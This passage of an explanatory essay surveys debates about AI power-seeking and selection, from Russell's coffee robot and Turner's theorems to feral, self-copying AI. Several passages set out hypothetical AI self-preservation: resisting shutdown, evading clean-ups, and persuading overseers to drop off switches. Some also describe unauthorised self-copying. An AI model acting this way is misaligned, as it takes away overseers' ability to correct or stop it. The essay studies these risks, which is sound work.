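Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, then described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot will necessarily press the button, even with no emotions or built-in survival instinct.

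Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and p is the chance that the human switches it off. The robot's expected value is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better for any p above 0, because nothing in the robot's goal counts against harming the human.

Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, asked LeCun for his response. LeCun gave five replies:

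1. The robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off.
2. Only someone unbelievably stupid would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards.
3. Only someone incompetent would leave out a way to add new safeguards when the machine misbehaved, as education and laws do for people.
4. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
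5. People could build a second machine solely to stop the first, and with similar computing power the specialist would always win.

The first reply is sound for goals that end, as with the AI that had to finish a task by Friday, but not for lasting ones. The replies about safeguards also work within Russell's example. If the makers set a penalty of 0.01 for harming the human, the robot presses the button only when the chance of a shutdown is above 1 in 100. But a penalty large enough for a cup of coffee may be too small when the robot has much more to gain, and the makers can only penalise harms they have thought of. LeCun's last reply assumes that people could trust the second machine.

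Zador disputed that killing humans would be a robot's best way to stay on. Unless the robot were all-powerful, attacking humans would be risky, because they would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If it were all-powerful, it would have endless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He thought killing all humans would be optimal in only a vanishingly small share of possible situations.

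Russell answered that his proof applied to the example as he had defined it, and that changing the example did not refute it. He added that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Zador had argued that the robot would not kill us, while Russell was also worried that we would lose control of it.

LeCun then compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people but which nobody would be stupid enough to build. He also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate each other. But orangutans eat fruit scattered thinly through the forest, so an orangutan might gain little by dominating the others. If so, instrumental reasoning would lead it not to try.

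The computer scientist Francesca Rossi also asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied, citing examples that included social media systems built to maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which he saw as an example of people correcting a goal when its side effects appeared. Russell thought this proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people.

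LeCun and Russell also interpreted climate change differently. LeCun had said that threats to humanity's existence must be explicitly designed as such. Russell replied that nobody designed fossil fuel companies to endanger humanity, but that people set them up to maximise profit and they became powerful enough to resist correction. The comparison supports Russell's point that harm can be accidental, but it is weak evidence about machines because the companies consist of humans.

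By the end, LeCun and Russell agreed on more than their tone suggested. Neither thought that AI would have a natural lust for power, and both thought that designing good goals is hard. LeCun also accepted that people cannot predict all the consequences of a goal and must therefore be able to change it. But he did not think there was a high risk that people would accidentally build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity and be unable to change its goal. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to run the remaining risk. Bengio added that as agents grow more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

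LeCun's strongest point in 2019 was that almost no AI system acted on its own. Developers trained a system in advance, and it then did its task without pursuing any goal in the world. This has changed. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes systems in which a user states a goal in ordinary language, a language model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in.

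### Counting end states

Russell's example shows that one goal can make it optimal to disable a human. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked whether the same kind of behaviour is optimal for most goals.

A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent stands in a corridor with a red door that leads to one room and a blue door that leads to three. It must choose a door and then stay in one of the rooms behind it forever. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so suppose that each room's value to it is drawn independently at random from the same distribution.

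1. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best one, so each has a 1 in 4 chance.
2. Three of the rooms are behind the blue door.
3. The best room is therefore behind the blue door 3 times in 4.

If the room behind the red door stands for shutdown, an agent with random goals will avoid shutdown three times in four, even though it has no fear of death and shutdown is no worse on average than any other room. If there were 99 rooms behind the blue door, it would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

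The theorem does not need random numbers. It starts from any goal, such as one that gives the four rooms the values 9, 4, 2 and 1, and considers every way of shuffling those values among the rooms. The 9 ends up behind the blue door in 18 of the 24 shuffles. Turner and colleagues proved that whenever one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of another choice's options, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Some technical conditions apply, such as that the two choices must lead to separate places.

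They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. By this measure, an agent with more options has more power. For example, if the value of each room is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent can expect 1/2 with one room to choose from, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three.

Gaining more power is not always the best plan, however. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later work of Turner's, gives a case in which the move that brings more power is optimal only one time in three. This can happen when gaining power requires a detour. Suppose one path leads to a junction from which an agent can reach three places, while another goes straight to two of them. The junction offers more choice, but an agent that dislikes delay will go there first only if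 it wants the third place.

Turner and colleagues also apply the theorem to the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations. Staying alive is therefore better for most goals, including those unrelated to the game's score. An agent that behaved like this would appear to have a survival instinct.

### Why the theorem doesn't predict destruction

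The theorem covers agents that act perfectly in small, simplified worlds where they can see everything. Turner and colleagues expect its main conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved this. They conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the gap is much wider. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that money would help him reach many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So separate arguments are needed to show that power would help many agents, that many agents would seek it, and that they would seek so much of it that humanity permanently lost control.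 He thinks the leading arguments establish at most the weaker claims.

One of Thorstad's objections concerns the way the theorem counts. Suppose the makers put nine harmless rooms behind the red door instead of one, and in each of them the agent does nothing but count sheep. Nine of the twelve rooms are now behind the red door, so most goals favour it, and the makers have solved the shutdown problem by adding rooms. If this seems too easy, it is probably because a sensible agent would regard the nine rooms as much the same. But then the number of rooms was never a good guide to what the agent would do. Thorstad calls his version of this example the Dreamland Problem.

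Thorstad also objects that training does not pick goals at random. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the numbers would make robbing her the better option, and if enough crimes such as blackmail and murder were added to the list, nearly all ways of shuffling the values would favour some crime. That does not mean he was lucky to turn out harmless, because his upbringing and moral sense made him much more likely to have some values than others. He expects the same of an intelligent system that learns values from reasonably good training.

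Both arguments can be correct. Suppose that training gives an AI the intended goal 99 times in 100 and a random goal otherwise. The AI would then resist shutdown 7 or 8 times in 1,000 in the corridor with one red room and three blue ones. The theorem applies only to the failures. Real failures are not random, because systems usually end up with goals close to the intended ones. Thorstad describes one that learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests. Such goals are less alarming than random ones, but an agent that valued keys for their own sake would still have a reason to stay switched on.

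Thorstad thinks advanced systems will make fewer such mistakes. Russell once imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours to test its drugs on. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that the model can identify what its users would want. It is much weaker evidence of what the model would do in charge of a laboratory, because the model was answering questions in a chat. Grok's speech about human parasites was weak evidence of hostility for the same reason.

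Keeping options open also doesn't have to mean destroying anyone. Turner and colleagues note that optimal agents will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans might close some options off, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with. An agent could also want power for a benign purpose, such as saving the whales.

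Tarsney defends the claim that power is a convergent goal more cautiously than Omohundro or Bostrom did. He finds some truth in it, but shows that many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a factory or a television station would give its owner more power depends on what the owner wants to achieve. Control over nearly everything is an exception, since it would help with almost any goal. The theory therefore predicts little about a weak agent, and more about an agent with a good chance of absolute power. Tarsney also assumes that agents consistently maximise expected value, which he admits is a substantial assumption.

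### What has to be added

Even an agent that wants more power will not destroy another species unless several further things are true.

1. **Its goals must keep benefiting from more resources.** One cup of coffee does not require a continent, but a project with no natural end might.
2. **It must come into conflict with the other species.** Either both need the same land, energy or materials, or the other species can interfere with its plans.
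3. **It must have enough power.** An attack that will probably fail is a bad way to reach any goal.
4. **Taking must be better than trading, bargaining or going elsewhere.** The dam company had no reason to poison the fish once someone offered to move them.
5. **It must care too little about the harm.** A small concern for the other species could be enough when peace costs almost nothing, but not when conquest would bring a great deal.

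An example with invented numbers shows how the last three conditions interact. Suppose an AI values taking everything at 100, a failed attempt at −50, and peaceful trade at 40. If its chance of success is s, an attack has an expected value of 100s − 50(1 − s), which is more than 40 only when s is above 60%. If the AI also subtracts 30 for the harm to people when it succeeds, it attacks only when s is above 75%. If it subtracts 60 or more, it never has a reason to attack, even if it is certain to win.

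The retaliation Zador describes would make an AI less likely to succeed in taking control and make failure worse for it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would make trade more valuable to it. Thorstad expects an AI to put a high value on not harming people, while Russell doubts that its makers can ensure this. Nobody knows what these chances and values would be for a future AI, and they could change as it became more powerful.

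An agent with too little concern for people might still not kill them. Tarsney gives several reasons why a very capable AI that wanted power could be catastrophic. Losing control of the future might itself be the catastrophe, the AI might use its power for a goal that is terrible for us, or it might enslave or kill us to protect its position.

### The frame problem

Heylighen, who finds no desire to dominate in language models, also thinks the paperclip story assumes an impossible kind of intelligence. He bases this on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless possible consequences matter to a decision.

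A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, so there are roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2,000 possible versions. No computer could examine all of these and choose the best. Planning in the real world is even harder. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for rust, termites, tree roots, earthquakes and sunspots, and for the ways its precautions interfered with each other.

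Animals and language models cope because they never consider most of the possibilities. In Heylighen's account, experience teaches them what is relevant, and a sense of relevance contains values. A language model learns what is relevant from human writing, so it learns human values as well. If asked to design the best possible paperclip factory, it would think about machines and steel. It would not think of using human flesh, even if that were technically possible, because nothing like it appears in sensible plans for factories. Forcing the model to care only about paperclips would bring back the frame problem and make the model less intelligent.

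Heylighen is right that no machine can calculate the perfect plan, which is a real objection to predicting AI behaviour from theorems about perfect agents. But a machine does not need a perfect plan to be dangerous. Chess programs cannot examine 10^88 sequences either, yet they beat every human player. Resources and survival are especially useful to an agent that cannot foresee everything. People save money without knowing which emergencies are coming. A machine could likewise learn the rule of thumb that it does better with more computers and without interruptions.

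Human values are also less reassuring than Heylighen suggests. He thinks criminal plans are rare in public writing, but crime novels and histories of war are full of them. The people who conquered the Americas and Tasmania had human values and a human sense of what was relevant, and they saw the people living on land they wanted as an obstacle. Heylighen accepts that an AI might take unethical steps to help a user, such as looking for incriminating evidence to blackmail the boss of a user who is about to lose their job. He expects developers to prevent this with rules and training. His argument therefore works better against the idea of a machine that turns everyone into paperclips than against the idea of one that harms particular people because they are in the way.

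### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for their work on neural networks, accepts the instrumental argument. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any intelligent AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He did not think people could keep such systems submissive once they were much cleverer than us, and proposed instead giving them something like maternal instincts, so that they would care about people even after becoming more powerful. A baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

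The proposal would change what the AI wants as an end in itself, but not its instrumental reasoning. A machine that cared for us would still have a reason to stay switched on, but it would want to stay on partly for our benefit. This would work only if its care for us outweighed any advantage it could gain by harming us. In 2019, LeCun expected built-in goals to do this.

A mother is a doubtful model in other ways. Natural selection favoured care for a mother's own offspring, and the same animal may ignore the young of others or eat them. Mothers also often overrule their babies. An AI that treated us as infants might keep us safe but take every important decision away from us, like the machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, objected to Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. LeCun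 replied that Hinton's proposal was a simpler version of an idea LeCun had supported for years, in which AI systems can act only on goals that people give them and within built-in limits, including submission to humans and empathy. Both men want to build in concern for people, but Hinton doesn't expect submission to last.

### The positions in 2026

Yudkowsky still holds the strongest version of the argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI would kill everyone, without claiming that it would hate us. Heylighen dismisses that scenario altogether. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments do not establish what they need to. Tarsney defends one premise but is unsure how much weight to give the argument as a whole.

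The dispute has also become more empirical. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) argues that recent criticisms do not remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden", so people who predict power-seeking must look for it in real systems. The paper uses a test with six kinds of task, based on classic instrumental goals such as those on Omohundro's list. A second AI model scores each answer between 0 and 1, and the test reports how many answers score above 0.5. This measures what a model writes in response to a described situation, which may differ from what it would do with real tools and something to lose.

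## Whether natural selection could give machines a drive to dominate, 2023 to 2026

Omohundro's chess robot protects itself because it has worked out that it can't win at chess if it is switched off. A deer runs from a wolf without working anything out. Deer that ran left more young than deer that didn't, and those young inherited an intrinsic drive to escape. Zador and LeCun thought that AI would have no such instinct because it did not have to evolve. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have disputed whether AI is starting to evolve, and whether evolution would make it selfish.

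Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that any alien mind, even one built by other aliens, almost certainly goes back to natural selection, the only natural process we know of that produces complex working parts. They therefore find it plausible that aliens would share some human vices, such as a hunger for power, unless they had completely left their evolutionary origins behind. Hawking's advice to look at ourselves works better for aliens than for AI, although selection has produced relatively peaceful bonobos as well as more violent chimpanzees.

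### What natural selection requires

The American biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions in 1970. Natural selection happens whenever all of them hold.

1. The individuals in a population differ in their form, workings or behaviour.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. These differences are heritable, so parents that leave many descendants tend to have offspring that do the same.

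Suppose companies use ten AI assistants, five that cut corners and five that are careful. Customers like quick results, so the companies replace each corner-cutter with three copies of itself and each careful assistant with one. The companies now have 15 corner-cutters and 5 careful assistants, so the share of corner-cutters has risen from 50% to 75%.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 gives the same answer. If the copies are exact, a trait's average rises by the covariance between the trait and the number of copies, divided by the average number of copies. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If a corner-cutter counts as 1 and a careful assistant as 0, the covariance is 0.5 and the average number of copies is 2, so the corner-cutters' share rises by 0.25.

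Lewontin's conditions and Price's equation apply whether or not genes are involved, and regardless of who makes the copies. The assistants did nothing to spread themselves, but the numbers would have been the same if they had copied themselves across the internet at the same rates. Much of the dispute about AI concerns whether it matters if a system copies itself or is copied by others.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

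The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between developers would breed selfish machines.

1. AI systems will vary, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them.
2. Each generation will resemble the last, because developers modify earlier systems, imitate successful ones and reuse the same data and designs.
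3. Some systems will spread more than others.
4. Lewontin's conditions therefore hold, and competition will weaken the safety measures that might have counteracted selection.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
6. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI not to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI may break the law only rarely, but it has every option the first one has and a few more. It will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable, so rivals will copy it or lose business, even if one developer is careful.

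Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require bad intentions. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, gets into an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats them both. Hendrycks expects selfish AIs to have little regard for people, which is closer to the dam company's indifference to the fish than to hatred.

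Selection can also favour helpfulness, for example towards relatives or partners who return favours. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect humans, because even a selfish person depends on other people, while AIs might eventually manage without them. He also doubts that AIs would keep humans for a second opinion. Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about voting, holds that a large group of fairly reliable judges is more accurate than one of them alone, but Hendrycks compares adding humans to a group of AIs to adding toddlers to a jury of adults, which would not improve its decisions.

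He also thinks AI could evolve very fast, since a human generation takes decades and programs could go through several generations in minutes. This depends on what counts as a generation. Developers take months to train a large language model, but they or the system itself can change its instructions, stored notes and tools in seconds.

The example of the two companies is persuasive because it assumes only that customers reward results without seeing how the AI got them, not that any AI wants to survive. But if fines are large and detection is likely, the law-abiding AI earns more and spreads instead.

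The example also doesn't produce a drive to dominate. An AI that breaks the law for its owner spreads because the owner profits, and the owner will delete it when a better one comes along. Selection would favour resistance to deletion only if AIs that resisted lasted longer than AIs that didn't. Hendrycks suggests they might do so by making themselves essential to power grids or financial systems, persuading their overseers that an off switch is a liability, or taking on human traits that arouse our compassion.

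Something like the appeal to compassion has already kept a model in service. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its chatbot, then restored it for paying customers within days after many users complained that they missed it. The model stayed available because people were attached to it, which doesn't show that the model itself wanted to last.

### Domestication and going feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that we can infer little about its character from this, because the conditions are a minimum that populations can meet in very different ways. In a 2009 book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compared evolving populations by placing them in an imaginary space whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own features instead of luck. The clearest cases of natural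 selection sit together in one region. Others lie further out, such as most computer viruses, which copy themselves but do not mutate.

AI lies some way out, for several reasons.

- **Inheritance.** Most animals inherit their traits only from their parents. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, so an AI's family tree is a tangle.
- **Size of changes.** Evolution usually works by small variations. Engineers can replace an entire design at once.
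- **Direction.** Mutations happen without regard to whether they will help. Engineers can predict, imperfectly, what a change will do and choose it for that reason.

Boudry and Friederich put most weight on which traits selection favors, and compare AI development to domestication. Farmers and dog breeders decide which animals reproduce, so Lewontin's conditions hold for poodles too. The genes for fluffy fur could be called selfish, since they have spread by appealing to people, but that doesn't make a poodle selfish or eager for power. Similarly, if customers and companies prefer obedient AI, even ruthless competition could make it more obedient. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear energy as other risky technologies that people developed without leaving them to blind selection.

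This is a good objection to the step from selection to selfishness, because breeding and natural selection both meet the conditions and have produced dogs and wolves from the same ancestors. But breeders sometimes get traits they did not want, such as the breathing trouble that came with bulldogs' flat faces. They can also select only for traits they notice. Hendrycks points out that an AI that only appears useful may spread as easily as one that is useful, so domestication works only as well as breeders can judge what they are breeding.

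Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one danger, which they consider grave. If very intelligent AIs "went feral", reproducing on their own and competing without human supervision, selection could favour those best at staying alive and eliminating competitors. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recounts a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. It rejects their view because computers would first have to learn to replicate without any human help, and to keep getting better at it.

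### Breeders, ecosystems and Tierra

In April 2026 *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published *Evolvable AI* by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. They warn that current trends may soon produce AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Müller studies how viruses evolve, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry co-wrote a standard book on the major transitions in evolution, rare events such as the origin of complex cells after which evolution works differently. The three fear that evolving AI could bring about another such transition, in which it replaces or dominates humans.

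They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as Boudry and Friederich's domesticators do. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without such control.

The breeder scenario is already common. Since the 1960s, programmers have used genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best, vary them and repeat. Developers now use similar cycles to improve language models and their instructions.

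One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. Its copies competed for the computer's memory and processing time, and random errors produced variants. Ray had not written parasitism into any program, but a parasite only 45 instructions long soon appeared. It had lost the ability to copy itself and used its neighbours' copying instructions instead. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites.

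Tierra is strong evidence that selection can produce selfish behaviour in unintelligent software without anyone intending it. The programs had no concept of a rival or wish to harm one. They never threatened people, because they could run only inside Ray's simulation.

The dispute concerns the systems between these extremes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model modify it, tests the result and adds it to the archive if it works. Müller and colleagues think such methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (also published by Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*), Boudry replies that people chose the tests, which involve fixing software bugs and solving coding problems. A program that fails them leaves few or no descendants,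 even if it has something like a desire to reproduce.

Boudry is right that this is breeding, but it selects for skill at writing and modifying software, which could help an AI get out of a computer system. Müller and colleagues make this their main objection to the comparison with domestic animals. Breeders have selected for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control other animals largely because people are cleverer.

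Boudry answers that cleverness doesn't bring a desire to escape. People have selected chess computers for ability over decades, and these computers now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. Like Samuel's checkers program, they are some evidence against inherent hostility but poor evidence about control, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since Boudry asks what an AI would want and Müller and colleagues ask whether people could still stop it.

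They also agree that evolving AI could improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations, but they draw opposite conclusions. Boudry and Friederich argue that intelligent direction makes the process less Darwinian and so less likely to breed selfishness. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, presents improvement by design in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* as a reason AI could evolve faster than anything alive. An AI that designed its own successors would fit neither scenario well, because selection would be neither blind nor directed by humans. The successors' goals would depend on what that AI was aiming at.

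### How a clean-up can breed evaders

Boudry's essay adds Darwinian selection to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. When the apprentice splits the enchanted broom, both halves go on fetching water. If the pieces also varied, those that survived the axe would produce the next generation of brooms. Müller and colleagues make the same point about antibiotics. Unless a treatment kills every bacterium, the survivors tend to be resistant, and they multiply.

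Suppose a million copies of a feral program are running on the world's computers. One copy in 1,000 is an evader, which is harder to find, perhaps only because it has an unusual file name. Each clean-up removes 50% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the evaders. The survivors then multiply until there are a million copies again.

The first clean-up leaves 499,500 of the 999,000 ordinary copies and 900 of the 1,000 evaders, which raises the ratio from one evader per 999 ordinary copies to one per 555. The ratio stays the same when the survivors multiply back to a million, so each round multiplies it by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

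| Clean-ups so far | Evaders' share of all copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 9.9% |
| 12 | 53.7% |
| 16 | 92.4% |
| 20 | 99.2% |

The clean-ups would seem to work for the first eight rounds, because more than nine in ten copies would still be easy to remove. After twelve rounds, most copies would be evaders, and each new clean-up would remove far fewer copies than the first did, even though no evader planned this or wanted to survive.

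If each clean-up instead removed 50% of the evaders and 10% of the ordinary copies, the odds would fall by the same factor. After twelve rounds there would be about one evader for every 1.2 million ordinary copies, so a population of a million would probably contain none.

Regrowth matters even more than the removal rates. Suppose the clean-ups again remove 50% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the evaders, but the survivors cannot multiply. After twelve rounds the evaders are again in the majority, but only about 526 of the original million copies remain, 282 evaders and 244 ordinary copies. This is why Müller and colleagues mainly recommend that humans must keep complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce.

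The example also applies to a laboratory that tests its AI models and discards the dishonest ones. Dishonesty becomes rarer, as Boudry expects, if the laboratory discards a larger share of dishonest models than of honest ones, but testing favours any dishonest models that pass more often than honest ones do. Researchers disagree about how often current models deceive anyone, so nobody can say with confidence which removal rates are more realistic.

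Boudry expects that some AI systems will go feral sooner or later, by accident or because somebody releases them, and that eradicating them would be very hard. But he doubts that this would end humanity. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning permanently, and he expects security experts to fight feral AIs with obedient ones. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. A reader commented on his essay that feral dogs still carry traits people bred into their ancestors and are more likely to lick a person than bite one, and that feral AI might also keep some of its docility.

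The comparison between feral AI and parasites is weaker than it looks, because old parasites and their hosts have usually had a long time to adapt to each other. The chytrid fungus and the brown tree snake destroyed many populations of animals that had not adapted to them. A parasite that kills its only kind of host also dies out, which limits the harm it can do. Feral AI would have that reason to spare people only while it needed them to run the power stations and replace the computers. Müller and colleagues expect any efficient self-copying system to eventually divert resources that people need. This harm would be a by-product and would not require superior intelligence. They point out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals despite having no brain.

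### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues objected to Boudry and Friederich's picture of domestication. Companies publish the internal settings of some models, called open-weight models, which anyone can then copy and change. Müller and colleagues thought that with so many people selecting for so many things, the result would look more like ecology than farming.

Boudry replied that thousands of farmers, often without any plan, produced the crops and dogs of the Middle Ages, and that most domestication happened this way. People who want different things from AI may also breed it in different directions, as they did with greyhounds and poodles, which makes it less likely that every lineage will end up selfish. If a criminal breeds AI to attack computers, the AI may do great harm, but the purpose behind the harm is the criminal's.

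Boudry's distinction between breeding and an ecosystem works well for greyhounds, but less well for a spammer who sends out thousands of AI-written messages, keeps whatever gets past the filters and asks an AI for more like it. The spammer wants money and may have no idea why some messages get through. The filters determine which messages survive, but nobody designed them for breeding. The spammer supplies the goal but doesn't understand or choose the traits, which is one reason to suspect that the line between breeding and an ecosystem isn't sharp.

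In July 2026 *PNAS* published Boudry's commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", on the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, along with their response, *Reply to Boudry*. According to the response, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but considered their estimate of how close it is "overstated".

Their best argument in the reply is that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by how they behave, so even a careful breeder could miss a rare but catastrophic fault and fail to select against it. Suppose an AI does something catastrophic once in every 10,000 tasks. A company that runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a million people then give the AI one task a day, it will fail this way about 100 times a day.

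Müller and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without instructions or authorisation, but accept that evolution did not produce this ability. For natural selection to change these systems, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and compete for long enough.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment. It holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They go further and conclude that the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, a rule that would let the most pessimistic expert set policy. The Rio wording doesn't require this. It covers only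 cost-effective measures, and people can't judge whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how likely the danger is.

Boudry's argument that the danger is distant is also partly a forecast. Szathmáry and his colleagues had ended their paper with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterwards. Boudry accepts that feral AI isn't moonshine, and would probably ban self-replicating agents outright, but he disputes that current methods have brought us to the brink of it.

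Müller and colleagues warned that evolving AI might be near a "Wuhan moment", with effects around the world. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while people have bred AI throughout its short history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that scientists already knew, before the pandemic, the routes by which new animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter rules could have restricted those routes.

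### When a system becomes a lineage

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter published in the same journal eight days after the reply, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think that regulators can't enforce it as it stands. They want an assessment of whether an AI system has these five properties:

1. It can copy itself or start new instances of itself.
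2. Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
3. Something makes the versions differ, such as the system rewriting itself or developers merging two models.
4. Something favours some versions over others, such as test scores, sales or avoiding detection.
5. It can act on the world outside, for instance through a web browser, cloud computing or a robot.

The second, third and fourth properties roughly match Lewontin's conditions. Tierra had the first four but could not reach anything outside itself. New versions of an ordinary chatbot sell well or badly, but the company makes the copies. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run is a harder case, and Rana and Singh cite it as a reason for urgency.

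They propose that developers keep records of each system's ancestry and follow firm rules. No AI could obtain cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would test beforehand that it still shut down in unfamiliar conditions. Some of these rules are easy to check. It would be much harder to measure how customers' choices and the evasion of filters select for certain systems, because this happens gradually and outside any one company.

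### Whether language models have anything to preserve

Heylighen explains drives by what living things must do to survive. An organism is a flow of matter and energy that dies if the flow stops, so it must keep taking in food and repairing itself. A river does nothing to keep itself flowing in a drought, but a thirsty animal will walk a long way to a water hole. The animals that searched for water were the ones that survived, so selection favored the drive to search.

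Organisms also evolved ways of judging danger before it kills them. An animal's sense of taste, for example, makes it spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen argues that values begin with such judgements of what helps or threatens survival. A language model has had no such history. It produces answers for people, takes its goals from their requests, and doesn't have to find its own electricity, so he finds no drive to survive or dominate in it.

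This convincingly explains why today's models differ from animals, but it doesn't rule out selfish behaviour in future models. A virus has no metabolism and does nothing to maintain itself between hosts, yet selection has made some viruses very good at exploiting their hosts. If copies of an AI varied and competed without supervision, selection could favour whatever helped them spread, even if they didn't need to feed themselves.

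### Control without a drive

Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, agrees that language models have no final goal of their own. He compares the goals in a model to the water in a river, since millions of users keep bringing new ones. He also doubts Hendrycks's argument, because AI seems to lack much of what natural selection normally works on, such as large populations of variants, reproduction and death. He thinks AI could end up in control anyway, because people are pursuing its instrumental goals for it.

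An AI company protects its models from theft, interference and shutdown. It guards their settings against tampering, makes them more capable and efficient, and raises money for more computers and electricity. These aims match most of the goals that Omohundro and Bostrom expected a machine to pursue for itself. The company has its own reasons, but the AI becomes stronger and better protected, and people hand it more of their decisions. Estep calls this gradual transfer of control "instrumental succession". As a sign of it, he cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026.

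That figure comes from the company itself, and writing code isn't the same as deciding what to build. Estep's argument resembles Butler's, except that an AI, unlike a steam engine or a field of wheat, can take over people's decisions. The argument therefore depends on how much people delegate and whether they can take those decisions back. It concerns a loss of control, not an attack. Coming to power this way would not determine whether an AI treated people well or badly.

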